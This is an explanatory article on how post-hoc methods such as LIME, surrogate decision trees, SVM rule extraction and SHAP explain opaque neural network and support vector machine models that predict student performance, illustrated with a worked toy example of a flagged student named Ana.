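# Explaining neural networks and support vector machines that predict student performance

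## Student models that cannot be read directly

Student performance prediction uses records that a school, university or online course already keeps to estimate how a student will do later. A developer trains a model on the records and results of past students, then applies it to students who have no result yet. Institutions build early warning systems on these models so that staff can offer help before a student fails an exam or leaves. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, count these systems among the high-stakes uses of AI in education. They note that the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, treats most educational applications of AI as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight for them.

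A teacher who receives a warning about a student will want to know the reason for it. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that a person cannot find the reason by inspecting their trained parameters, which are numbers. Neural networks are the usual example, and some support vector machines are also opaque.

### What the models predict, and from what

The simplest task is to predict whether a student will pass. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) did this for five massive open online courses (MOOCs). They used clickstreams, which are time-stamped records of every video a student played, paused or skipped through and every quiz the student submitted. From each week of clicks they computed 42 features, or inputs to the model, such as the number of sessions and the average delay before watching a new lecture. Three features measured how regular a student's habits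 were, 13 measured engagement, 22 described video use and 4 tracked whether the student kept to the course schedule. Over a ten-week course, each student is therefore represented by 420 numbers, from which the model computes one probability of passing. Grades were used in an earlier step, where a simple model based on the first two weeks' assignment marks removed students who were almost certain to fail, since predicting their results doesn't require a complex model.

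Universities have longer records. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) reports that developers of dropout models use enrolment records, grade histories and course logs, and that academic features repeatedly prove the most predictive. These include the rate of failed courses, whether a student's grades are rising or falling, and how quickly the student accumulates credits.

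*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026) uses 84.5 million logged events from 52 offerings of one introductory computer science course on the edX platform. It summarises 14 days of a student's activity in 28 features and counts the student as a dropout if the log shows no events in the next 14 days. Because this definition includes students who return after those two weeks, explaining a model's output means explaining why it predicted inactivity, which may be temporary. Of the sampled cases, 33.7% met the definition. The best of five models was right in about 76% of test cases, compared with about 66% for a model that always predicted "stays".

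Models in tutoring software usually predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. This task is called knowledge tracing, which *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes as following a learner's knowledge as it changes over time. The input is the sequence of exercises a student has tried, each marked right or wrong. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) trained three specialised networks, each with fewer than a million parameters, on the answers of 12,800 mathematics students and tested them on 1,600 others. The networks predicted between 71.8% and 72.8% of answers correctly, against 66.5% for a baseline that used only how often students in general get each question right. Without training on the task, GPT-4o-mini and two other general-purpose language models, all small by the standards of late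 2026, did no better than the baseline. The specialised networks also cost less than two dollars a year to run for 100,000 students, which partly explains why developers still build them.

Some models predict a behaviour instead of a result. "Gaming the system" means exploiting a tutoring program to get answers, for instance by clicking through its hints until the solution appears or guessing rapidly. According to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), earlier studies have repeatedly found that students who do more of it learn less. Models that detect gaming can use very simple features. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) fed their detector yes/no facts about each of five consecutive actions, such as whether the student typed the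 same answer into a different part of the problem.

### Why a linear model can be read

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here the *x*'s are the student's features, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. If the weight on missed quizzes is 0.8, every missed quiz adds 0.8 to the sum and multiplies the odds of failing by about 2.2, whatever the student's other features are. This makes the model readable, because the weight fully describes what the feature does. In *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) turned this property into a criterion by calling a model explainable if its decision is a sum of contributions that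 each depend on one or two inputs.

A model's weights can be readable without making sense. Gheisari and Salarian (2026), in *Analysis and Prediction of At-Risk Students Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, fitted a logistic regression to 1,027 student records from a Sydney college and reported 99% accuracy, with a coefficient of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for holding a student visa. No real change in a student's odds could be that large, so a reader of the weights can at least see that something is wrong. Weights usually grow this large when a feature separates the two outcomes perfectly, and the study's 14 features include enrolment status, described as whether the student completed or withdrew, which is the outcome itself.

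### The support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) keeps some of its training students and compares each new student with them. Its decision function, in the form Van Belle and colleagues give, is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b$$

In this formula, *x* is the new student's list of features and *x*ᵢ is the list for a training student, whose outcome *y*ᵢ is coded as, say, +1 for a fail and −1 for a pass. The kernel *K* measures how similar the two students are, and αᵢ is the weight the model learned for the training student. If the total is positive, the model predicts a fail. Most training students have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the total. The rest, called support vectors, are the students the model classified incorrectly or only narrowly classified correctly.

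Whether a person can read an SVM directly depends on its kernel. The linear kernel multiplies two students' values for each feature and adds the products. Swapping the order of the sums over students and features then gives each feature a single weight, $w_j = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_{ij}$. An SVM with a linear kernel is therefore a linear model, and a person can read it as one.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a common choice for data that no straight line separates, is

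$$K(x_i, x) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x\rVert^2} = \prod_j e^{-\gamma (x_{ij} - x_j)^2}$$

where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The product on the right is the obstacle, since every feature's effect gets multiplied by the effects of all the others. Suppose there are three yes/no features and γ is 1. The squared distance between two students is then just the number of features on which they differ, and similarity is 1 for identical students, 0.37 after one difference and 0.14 after two. Take a stored student who missed quizzes and submitted late but watched the videos. For a new student with the same record, a switch from "missed quizzes" to "did the quizzes" lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.37, a drop of 0.63. For a new student who also skipped the videos, the same switch lowers it from 0.37 to 0.14, a drop of 0.23. The trained model adds up many such terms, one for each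 support vector, and nowhere in it is there a number that belongs to missed quizzes.

Support vector machines vary in how directly they can be read. Van Belle and colleagues expanded the RBF kernel into terms that involve one feature, terms that involve two, and a remainder that involves three or more. A chart of the one- and two-feature terms describes the model well if the remainder is small, which is more often the case when the kernel parameter γ is small. Their method fails by their own criterion when the remainder is large.

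The difference between kernels explains an inconsistency in the education literature. Swamy and colleagues list SVMs with linear regression and decision trees as "simple, but interpretable" techniques. In a review of reviews, *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, Gunasekara and Saarela call the SVM a linear model but, in the same paragraph, presume it is less explainable than decision trees. An SVM is a linear model only when its kernel is linear. As *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) explains, a linear kernel gives an interpretable boundary, while a nonlinear kernel is more flexible but less interpretable. In practice, both types are called SVMs. Gheisari and Salarian trained one of each, and the linear version scored higher, but the flaw in their features makes the comparison of little use.

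### The recurrent network

Knowledge tracing needs a model that takes in a sequence. Deep knowledge tracing, the approach that brought neural networks to this task, uses a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one answer to the next. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *RegKT*, write it as

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}\,x_t + W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + b_h), \qquad y_t = \sigma(W_{y}\,h_t + b_y)$$

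The input *x*ₜ records which exercise the student tried and whether the answer was right. With 20 exercises it has 40 entries, one for each combination of exercise and result, and exactly one entry is 1 while the rest are 0. The matrix $W_{hx}$ maps this input into the hidden state, $W_{hh}$ adds the contribution of the previous state $h_{t-1}$, and the function tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. $W_y$ then turns the new state into *y*ₜ, which gives the probability of a correct answer for each exercise. The pass/fail model of Swamy and colleagues is also a recurrent network, with added gates that control how much of the old state is kept and a second pass that goes through the weeks backwards.

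All the network's parameters can be inspected, but they don't explain its predictions, partly because the effect of an answer depends on what came before it. Consider a tanh network whose hidden state is a single number, with a weight of 2 on the previous state and 1 on the input. If the previous state is 0, a correct answer makes the new state 0.76 instead of 0. If the previous state is 0.9, the same answer makes it 0.99 instead of 0.95. In a real network, this happens in many dimensions at once and again at every later step.

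The hidden state is also hard to read because no single entry stands for anything in particular. Older models of learning have named parameters. Item response theory gives each student an ability and each exercise a difficulty, and Bayesian knowledge tracing has a probability of learning a skill and a probability of slipping on one already learned. A deep knowledge tracing network is trained only to predict the next answer, so its hidden state can hold whatever numbers do that well. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) reported that it was hard to work out how the hidden state represents a student's knowledge, and *DIKT* (2026) describes most deep models in much the same terms. Even a very small hidden state can be hard to interpret. Girard and colleagues reduced theirs to two numbers so that they could plot every student as a point, but they still used an outside estimate of each student's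 ability, from item response theory, to help make sense of the clusters.

### A toy model, and a student called Ana

If a model is small enough to write out in full, an explanation of it can be checked against the truth. Suppose a course records three yes/no features for each student: missed quizzes (M), late submissions (L) and low video time (V). The model predicts the risk of failing as follows.

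| Missed quizzes (M) | Late submissions (L) | Predicted risk, whatever V is |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | 0.70 |

The course flags every student whose risk is above 0.50. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) describes this cut-off as common in work on student success. Ana has missed quizzes, submitted late and watched little video. Her risk is 0.70, so the course flags her.

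Missed quizzes alone add 0.20 to the lowest risk and late submissions alone add 0.10, so a student with both would be at 0.40 if the two effects simply added up. The model gives 0.70, and the remaining 0.30 comes from the combination. A logistic regression with one weight per feature cannot reproduce the table. If it matched the first three rows exactly, it would put Ana at 0.49, too low for a warning. Much of the appeal of opaque models is that they can learn combinations like this one without anyone specifying them. Eight cases fit in a short table, but with 420 features the table would be too long to write down, so a method for explaining the model has to work from a sample of it.

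### What counts as an explanation

A local explanation accounts for one student's prediction, such as why Ana's risk is 0.70. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many students, for example that it flags every student who both misses quizzes and submits late, and no one else.

A model is interpretable by design if its own parameters serve as the explanation, as the weights of a logistic regression do. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, often with access only to the model's inputs and outputs. The best-known post-hoc methods are LIME, which fits a simple model around one student, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "interpretable by design" is a claim that needs checking. Researchers had considered attention mechanisms,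 the parts of a language model that weight some words above others, interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on what the weights reveal.

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with separating faithfulness from plausibility, which authors often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, while plausibility is how well it fits what a person already believes, and so how convincing it is. Suppose Ana's teacher reads that the model flagged Ana because she hardly watches the videos. Most teachers would find this reason sensible, since Ana does hardly watch them. But the reason is false, because V never changes the output, and Ana's risk would stay at 0.70 even if she watched every video in the course. The teacher cannot detect this error from the explanation alone. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness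 by eye would have to understand the model already, so they would not need the explanation. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires tests on the model.

Pinto and Paquette see the same risk in post-hoc methods generally. They argue that these methods appeal to people partly because the results look plausible and are easy to follow, but that it is hard to establish from inputs and outputs alone whether the results are faithful to the model.

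An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when the input, the random seed or the data change slightly. Pinto and Paquette treat stability as a precondition of faithfulness. If a method attributes the prediction for Ana to her missed quizzes on one run and only to her late submissions on the next, while the model and her record stay the same, at least one of the explanations is incomplete. But a stable method can still be unfaithful, for example if it attributes the prediction to her video time on every run when the model did not rely on it.

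## Imitating the model with a simpler one

One way to explain an opaque model is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to copy its outputs, and then interpret the surrogate. A local surrogate only needs to match the original for students who resemble a particular student, while a global surrogate needs to match it for all students. Both are trained on the original model's outputs rather than students' real results. A model trained on the real results would be another predictor, and it could be right where the original is wrong.

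### LIME step by step

The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It has five steps:

1. Choose the student whose prediction needs explaining.
2. Generate synthetic students by randomly changing some of that student's features.
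3. Run the opaque model on every synthetic student and record the output.
4. Give each synthetic student a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real one.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted outputs, and read its weights as the explanation.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applies these steps to models that predict success in a course. In Ribeiro and colleagues' notation, the explanation of a student *x* is

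$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the opaque model and *G* is the set of surrogates under consideration, here all linear models. The first term measures how badly a surrogate *g* copies the model near the student:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each *z* is a synthetic student, and *z*′ describes that student with a 1 for each feature that matches the real student and a 0 for each feature that doesn't. The squared difference is the surrogate's error on that synthetic student. The factor πₓ(*z*) gives the error less weight as the distance *D* from the real student grows, and the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls.

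The second term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used a hard limit, making the penalty infinite for a surrogate with more than *K* features and zero otherwise. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long, so they chose the features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then fitted the selected features' weights by ordinary least squares.

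### What LIME gives for Ana

The toy model has only eight possible students, so sampling is unnecessary. Ana has all three features, so her simplified description is 1 for each of missed quizzes, late submissions and low video time. The table shows the linear surrogate for three widths.

| Surrogate | Missed quizzes | Late submissions | Low video time | Risk it gives Ana | Risk it gives a student with none of the three |
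|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight students count equally | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Default width in the LIME software | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Only Ana and her nearest neighbours count | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| The model itself | | | | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The nearest neighbours are the three students who differ from Ana on one feature. If she had done her quizzes, her risk would be 0.20 instead of 0.70, so the narrow surrogate gives missed quizzes a weight of 0.50. The equal-weight surrogate gives them a weight of 0.35 because it averages that drop with the smaller drop of 0.20 for students who submit on time.

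Both numbers are correct, but for different questions. A teacher who wants to know how much the quizzes affect Ana's own prediction needs 0.50, because 0.35 understates the effect. But the narrow weights can't be added up. Each includes the whole 0.30 from the combination of missed quizzes and late submissions, so their sum counts it twice. That is why the narrow surrogate gives a student with none of the features an impossible risk of −0.20. It describes the model accurately when one of Ana's features changes, but is useless when three do.

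Low video time gets a weight of zero in every row, which would correct the teacher who thought Ana's video habits had triggered the warning. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default version of LIME for tabular data and proved that any feature the opaque model ignores gets zero weight, apart from sampling noise. They also proved that if the opaque model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own.

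### How local is the neighbourhood?

The LIME documentation gives a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. In the version that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed, a synthetic student who differs from the real one on *k* of *d* features has the weight $e^{-k/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width. With the default width, the weight is $e^{-0.89\,k/d}$, so even a synthetic student who differs on every feature has 41% of the weight of an exact match. For Ana, the default therefore gives almost the same result as weighting all the synthetic students equally. The table assumes that yes and no are equally common in the sample.

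The default is even less local with more features. The software divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of students and assigns each synthetic student a random range for every feature. With the 420 features of a ten-week online course, a synthetic student differs from the real one on about 315. That number varies little, so about 95% of the synthetic students get weights between 0.49 and 0.54. The surrogate is therefore close to a linear summary of the model over the whole range of the data, although teachers receive it as an explanation of one student.

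With a narrower width, hardly any synthetic students count, so the result needs many more samples to become stable, and the software's penalty on large weights pulls all the simpler model's weights towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for this reason and consider the default satisfactory.

They also found that the sign of a weight can depend on the width, and showed this in a kernel model trained on wine data. The same thing happens in the toy model if we change it so that late submission lowers the risk by 0.20 for students who do their quizzes but raises it by 0.10 for those who miss them. With equal weights, the surrogate would give late submission −0.05, which suggests that it protects Ana. Fitted only to her neighbours, the surrogate would give +0.10. The second sign is the right one for her, but a teacher who saw only the first explanation could not tell from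 it that the sign was wrong.

The four ranges also affect the result. The default software's explanations use ranges such as "between two and five missed quizzes". Two students who fall in the same range on every feature therefore get the same explanation, except for noise, even if the model gives them different risks. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a feature's weight equals the model's coefficient times the difference between the average value in the student's range and the average across the other ranges. If there are five equal ranges and the student is in the middle one, this difference is zero. In one of their experiments, switching from four ranges to five brought the weights of all ten features close to zero, although the model used all of them. The explanation for a student with average habits could therefore make the most important features seem irrelevant.

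### Noise, impossible students and the ten-feature limit

LIME draws its synthetic students at random, 5,000 of them by default, so a second run on the same student and model gives somewhat different weights. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that two runs can conflict, depending on the width. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, since it only picks one of the possible results. Drawing more samples helps, because Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights converge to fixed values as the sample grows. They also routinely ran LIME 100 times on the same case to show how much the weights varied. A school could do the same before showing a teacher the ranking of a student's features.

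*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address instability. S-LIME, for example, estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, while OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against closeness to the model. Choosing among the variants is difficult because about half have no public code and many developers compared theirs only with the original LIME.

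More samples don't make the synthetic students realistic, because the software draws each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the sample therefore doesn't preserve correlations in the training data. The online-course features that Swamy and colleagues used include the number of sessions and the total time spent on videos. A synthetic student can easily be in the lowest quarter for sessions and the highest quarter for video time, which is rare or impossible in practice. For recurrent networks, the LIME package turns each combination of feature and week into a separate column, so a synthetic student may be highly active in week 3, absent in week 4 and highly active again in week 5.

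An opaque model still produces an output for students unlike any in its training data, but its training does not make that output reliable. In a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, such a student has a similarity near zero to every support vector, so the output is close to the constant *b*. A surrogate fitted to many such outputs partly describes how the model behaves in regions of the input space that contain no students.

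The default explanation also lists at most ten features. For a model with 420 inputs, it leaves out at least 410, and a reader can't tell whether a missing feature was irrelevant or ranked eleventh. Swamy and colleagues attribute LIME's distance from the other methods they tested to this short list. A developer can raise the limit, but Ribeiro and colleagues set one because they thought nobody could make sense of hundreds of weights.

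Some newer variants replace the linear surrogate. A linear model cannot represent the combination in Ana's case, but a small decision tree could reproduce it exactly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues for trees because a surrogate has to be simple but must also have enough capacity to follow the model's local boundary. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) instead fits a curve made of straight segments and draws its samples from a small ball around the case. Its method, HF-LIME, copied the original models more closely than LIME did on all the datasets and classifiers in the study, which included a neural network, and its results varied less. The drawback is that the explanation has more parts than a list of weights.

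LIME can still expose large errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held out from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. These words have nothing to do with religion, so an error like this is easy to spot despite the noise. If Gheisari and Salarian's model had been opaque, LIME might have revealed in the same way that they had left enrolment status among their features.

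### A tree that copies the whole model

The usual surrogate for a global explanation is a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the features. *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) describes the standard procedure for a support vector machine, which is to train the machine, replace each training student's outcome with the machine's prediction, and fit a tree to the relabelled data. The same procedure works for a neural network. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, is an early method for extracting trees from networks.

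For the toy course, the tree needs two questions. The first is whether the student has missed quizzes. If not, there is no warning. If so, the second question is whether the student has late submissions, and a yes leads to a warning. The tree matches the model's decision for all eight possible students, and a teacher can check any warning against it in seconds.

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because each question splits the students into smaller groups. With a surrogate tree, the developer can generate as many synthetic students as needed and label them with the opaque model, so even the lower branches can be based on many cases. However, sampling each feature independently would create unrealistic students, as it does in LIME.

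The size of the tree depends on the model. Suppose a model counts ten yes/no warning signs and flags anyone with five or more. A person can state this rule in one sentence, and a linear model can express it with ten equal weights. A tree tests the signs one at a time and branches on each answer, so it needs 462 endpoints to copy the rule exactly. If the developer prunes it to a dozen, the model will appear to check particular signs in a particular order. A surrogate's form limits what it can reveal, so a large or inaccurate tree may only mean that the model adds up many small effects.

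### Rules from support vector machines

Each path from the top of a tree to an endpoint is an if-then rule. In the 2000s, researchers developed several ways to extract such rules from support vector machines. Barakat and Diederich sort these methods in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2005), using a scheme that Diederich and other colleagues devised for neural networks in the 1990s. "Pedagogical" methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, as the tree above does. "Decompositional" methods use the model's internal parts, which for a support vector machine are the support vectors and their weights. "Eclectic" methods combine the two.

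A decompositional method builds its rules from the geometry of the model. In *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002) grouped the training cases of each class into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. They drew a box around each prototype that extended to the farthest support vector in the cluster. If the box contained a support vector from the other class, or overlapped with that class in certain other ways, the algorithm divided the data into more clusters and tried again. Each final box became a rule that sets lower and upper limits for the features.

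On a standard dataset of iris flowers, these rules misclassified 4.7% of the test cases on average, compared with 3% for the support vector machine. But the dataset has only four measurements per flower. As *White-box Induction From SVM Models* points out, every rule from this method contains every input, so a rule about a student in a ten-week online course would have 420 conditions.

Barakat and Diederich's eclectic method avoids this problem. They took only the support vectors from the training data, replaced their real labels with the support vector machine's predictions, and trained a decision tree on the result. The support vectors alone determine the boundary, so a tree trained on them should learn where it lies. On four medical datasets, the method produced between one and three rules, which matched the machine's predictions for 88% to 96% of test patients.

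Those figures are less impressive than they look. All four machines had linear kernels, so a person could have read their weights directly, and the experiment doesn't show that the method works on an opaque machine. Agreement was highest for hepatitis, with a single rule that had one condition, but 48 of the 59 training patients in that dataset belonged to the same class, which makes agreement easy to reach. For heart disease, the rules were right about 82.5% of patients and the machine about 74%. The higher accuracy is useful to a doctor who wants predictions, but wherever the rules correct the machine, they fail to explain its prediction.

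The support vectors can also guide where to generate more data. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) generated extra cases close to the support vectors, labelled them with the support vector machine and trained a rule learner on all the data. Support vectors usually lie near the boundary, where a rule learner needs most of its examples to place its cut-offs. In their experiments on public datasets, the extra cases made the rules more accurate and easier to read. For a course warning system, this would mean generating student records with predicted risk close to the warning threshold, and few for students who are certain to pass.

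One can also explain a single prediction using the support vectors, without a surrogate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review, describes a method that reports which support vectors most influenced a prediction. These vectors contribute the largest terms, αᵢ*y*ᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*), to the decision function, and each represents a student from an earlier year. A teacher would learn that the machine flagged Ana largely because she resembles certain past students who failed. This explanation reflects the model accurately, but it doesn't identify the features that make the students alike.

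### Support vector machines trained on student data

Recent education research often compares support vector machines with other models. *Understanding the Disparities in Mathematics Performance* (2025) tested eight types of model on distinguishing pairs of performance levels. A support vector machine had the highest area under the ROC curve for low versus medium performers, and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, had the highest for the other two pairs. Logistic regression scored 0.79 on low versus medium, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Student Academic Performance Prediction* (2025) sorted students into low, medium and high marks with several models, including a support vector machine, a neural network and logistic regression. Both studies explained their models with SHAP, and the second used it even for logistic regression,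 which is not opaque.

Saqr and López-Pernas work through an example of LIME in *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a textbook chapter for education researchers. They trained a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel to predict final grades from 11 measures of online activity, such as the number of sessions, the number of active days, and how often and how regularly a student posted in the forum. They used 80% of the students for training and the other 57 for testing. The predictions for those 57 ranged from 13 points too low to 22 points too high.

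The student in the example had a predicted grade of 64.9, compared with an average prediction of 68.5. LIME, using 1,000 synthetic students, attributed most of the shortfall to forum activity. The student had posted 46 fewer contributions than average, which lowered the prediction by nearly 3 points, and irregular posting lowered it by slightly less. A high number of sessions raised it by about 1.5 points.

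LIME's surrogate had an R² of only 0.41, meaning that the linear model accounted for 41% of the variation in the support vector machine's outputs across the synthetic students. The two forum features also had the largest negative contributions in the chapter's other two methods, so that part of the explanation probably reflects the model. The small weights are less reliable. LIME gave the number of active days a positive contribution, whereas both other methods gave it a slightly negative one, so a tutor who told this student that their active days had helped might have been wrong.

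## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The weights in the narrow LIME surrogate added up to more than Ana's whole risk. Methods based on Shapley values prevent this. They subtract a reference prediction from the student's prediction and divide exactly that difference among the features. Here the reference is a student with none of the three warning signs, whose risk is 0.10. Ana's risk is 0.70, so there is 0.60 to divide.

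A simple way to divide a prediction is to start from the reference student, change one feature at a time to Ana's value, and credit each feature with the change it makes. Saqr and López-Pernas apply this procedure, known as Break Down, to the student whose predicted grade they also explained with LIME. They start from the average prediction and reach the student's own in eleven steps, one for each measure of online activity. They warn that the result depends on the order of the steps. For Ana, if missed quizzes come first, they raise the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, and late submissions then raise it to 0.70, so the quizzes get 0.20 and the late work 0.40. In the opposite order, late submissions get 0.10 and missed quizzes 0.50. Together, the two features raise the risk by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, and this extra amount always goes to whichever feature is changed second.

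### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together, by averaging over all the orders in which they could join. For Ana, missed quizzes get the average of 0.20 and 0.50, which is 0.35, and late submissions get the average of 0.10 and 0.40, which is 0.25. Low video time never changes the risk, so it gets 0. In general, the share of feature *i* is

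$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is a group of features that already have Ana's values, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those features are known. The bracket is what feature *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features there are six orders, and the calculation for missed quizzes is

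$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) = 0.35$$

where the four terms are for no known features, late submissions only, video time only, and both.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies all four of the axioms that Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) list in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, which are efficiency, symmetry, linearity and null player. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the whole difference, here 0.60. Symmetry means that two features get the same share if they add the same amount to every group. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of other models, its attributions are the sum of theirs. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any group, such as Ana's video time.

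The LIME surrogate that counted all eight students equally gave Ana the same three numbers as the Shapley calculation. The two methods agree whenever features interact only in pairs, but they differ when three or more interact. If a model added 0.30 to the risk only when three features occurred together, each feature would get a Shapley value of 0.10, but the equal-weight surrogate would give each 0.075 and leave a quarter of the effect unexplained.

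The four axioms concern how *v* is divided but leave the choice of *v* open, and most of the disagreement about Shapley values in machine learning is about that choice.

### What replaces an absent feature

A trained model needs a value for every input, so it cannot run on Ana's quiz record with the other fields left blank. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fills the blanks with values from other students. The version that Swamy and colleagues used replaces each absent feature with a random value from that feature's data. *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction over many such replacements.

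SHAP therefore masks features without changing the trained model, to measure how that model uses them. Retraining without a feature would instead measure whether the remaining data contain a substitute for it. Suppose quiz records and video records always coincide in a course. A developer who deletes the quiz feature and retrains will get a model that predicts equally well from video time, and could conclude that the quizzes don't matter. But the model that flagged Ana does rely on them, since replacing only her quiz value lowers her risk from 0.70 to 0.20.

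The replacement values come from a reference group, and the explanation changes with the group.

| Reference group | Its average risk | Missed quizzes | Late submissions | Low video time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student with none of the three signs | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All eight possible students, equally common | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Students who miss quizzes but submit on time | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
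| Students the course has already flagged | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row correctly divides the difference between Ana and that row's reference group. A teacher who asks why Ana was flagged, but not a classmate who misses just as many quizzes, needs the third row. That row doesn't prove that the model ignores quizzes. Developers often use a sample of the training data as the reference, so in a course where nearly everyone misses quizzes, missed quizzes will get a small attribution even if they strongly affect the model's predictions. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless its reference group is stated.

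For knowledge tracing, the reference must consist of whole sequences of answers. In *An Efficient and Generic Method for Interpreting Deep Learning based Knowledge Tracing*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) object to DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, partly because it relies heavily on reference samples, which they say are scarce in practice.

### How the variants compute it

The 420 features of a ten-week online course can form 2⁴²⁰ groups, or about 3 × 10¹²⁶, so no program can evaluate them all. The variants of SHAP differ mainly in how they avoid evaluating every group.

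KernelSHAP samples groups and fits a weighted linear model to the predictions, as LIME does. But LIME leaves the weights to the user's choice of width, whereas KernelSHAP uses the only weights that lead to Shapley values. In the form that Swamy and colleagues give, a group with *k* of the *n* features present has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, which forces the linear model to match the predictions for the reference and the student exactly. Among the other groups, those with very few or very many known features get the most weight because they are the most informative about single features. With 420 features, the groups with just one known feature have about 105 times as much total weight as those with 210.

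PermutationSHAP avoids the regression. It switches the features to the student's values one by one in a random order, then repeats this in reverse. For Ana, the order M, L, V gives those features 0.20, 0.40 and 0, the reverse gives them 0.50, 0.10 and 0, and the average is exact. Combinations of three or more features need more orders. One forward and reverse pass over 420 features runs the model about 840 times for each reference student. Swamy and colleagues included both variants to check their comparison, since two estimates of the same quantity should be close.

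TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but works only on decision trees and sums of trees. It uses each tree's structure to combine the groups of inputs without listing them, and linearity lets it add the results across trees. Padi and colleagues chose gradient-boosted trees over a neural network for an attribution study partly for this speed and exactness. For networks, Gradient SHAP speeds up the calculation by using the slope of the output with respect to the inputs.

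### Features that move together

Student records contain many overlapping features. Padi and colleagues computed 13 features from the logs of ASSISTments, a mathematics tutoring platform. In the 2012 data, ten of the 78 feature pairs had a rank correlation of at least 0.40 in absolute value. The correlation between a student's position in the exercise sequence and the current session number was 0.92.

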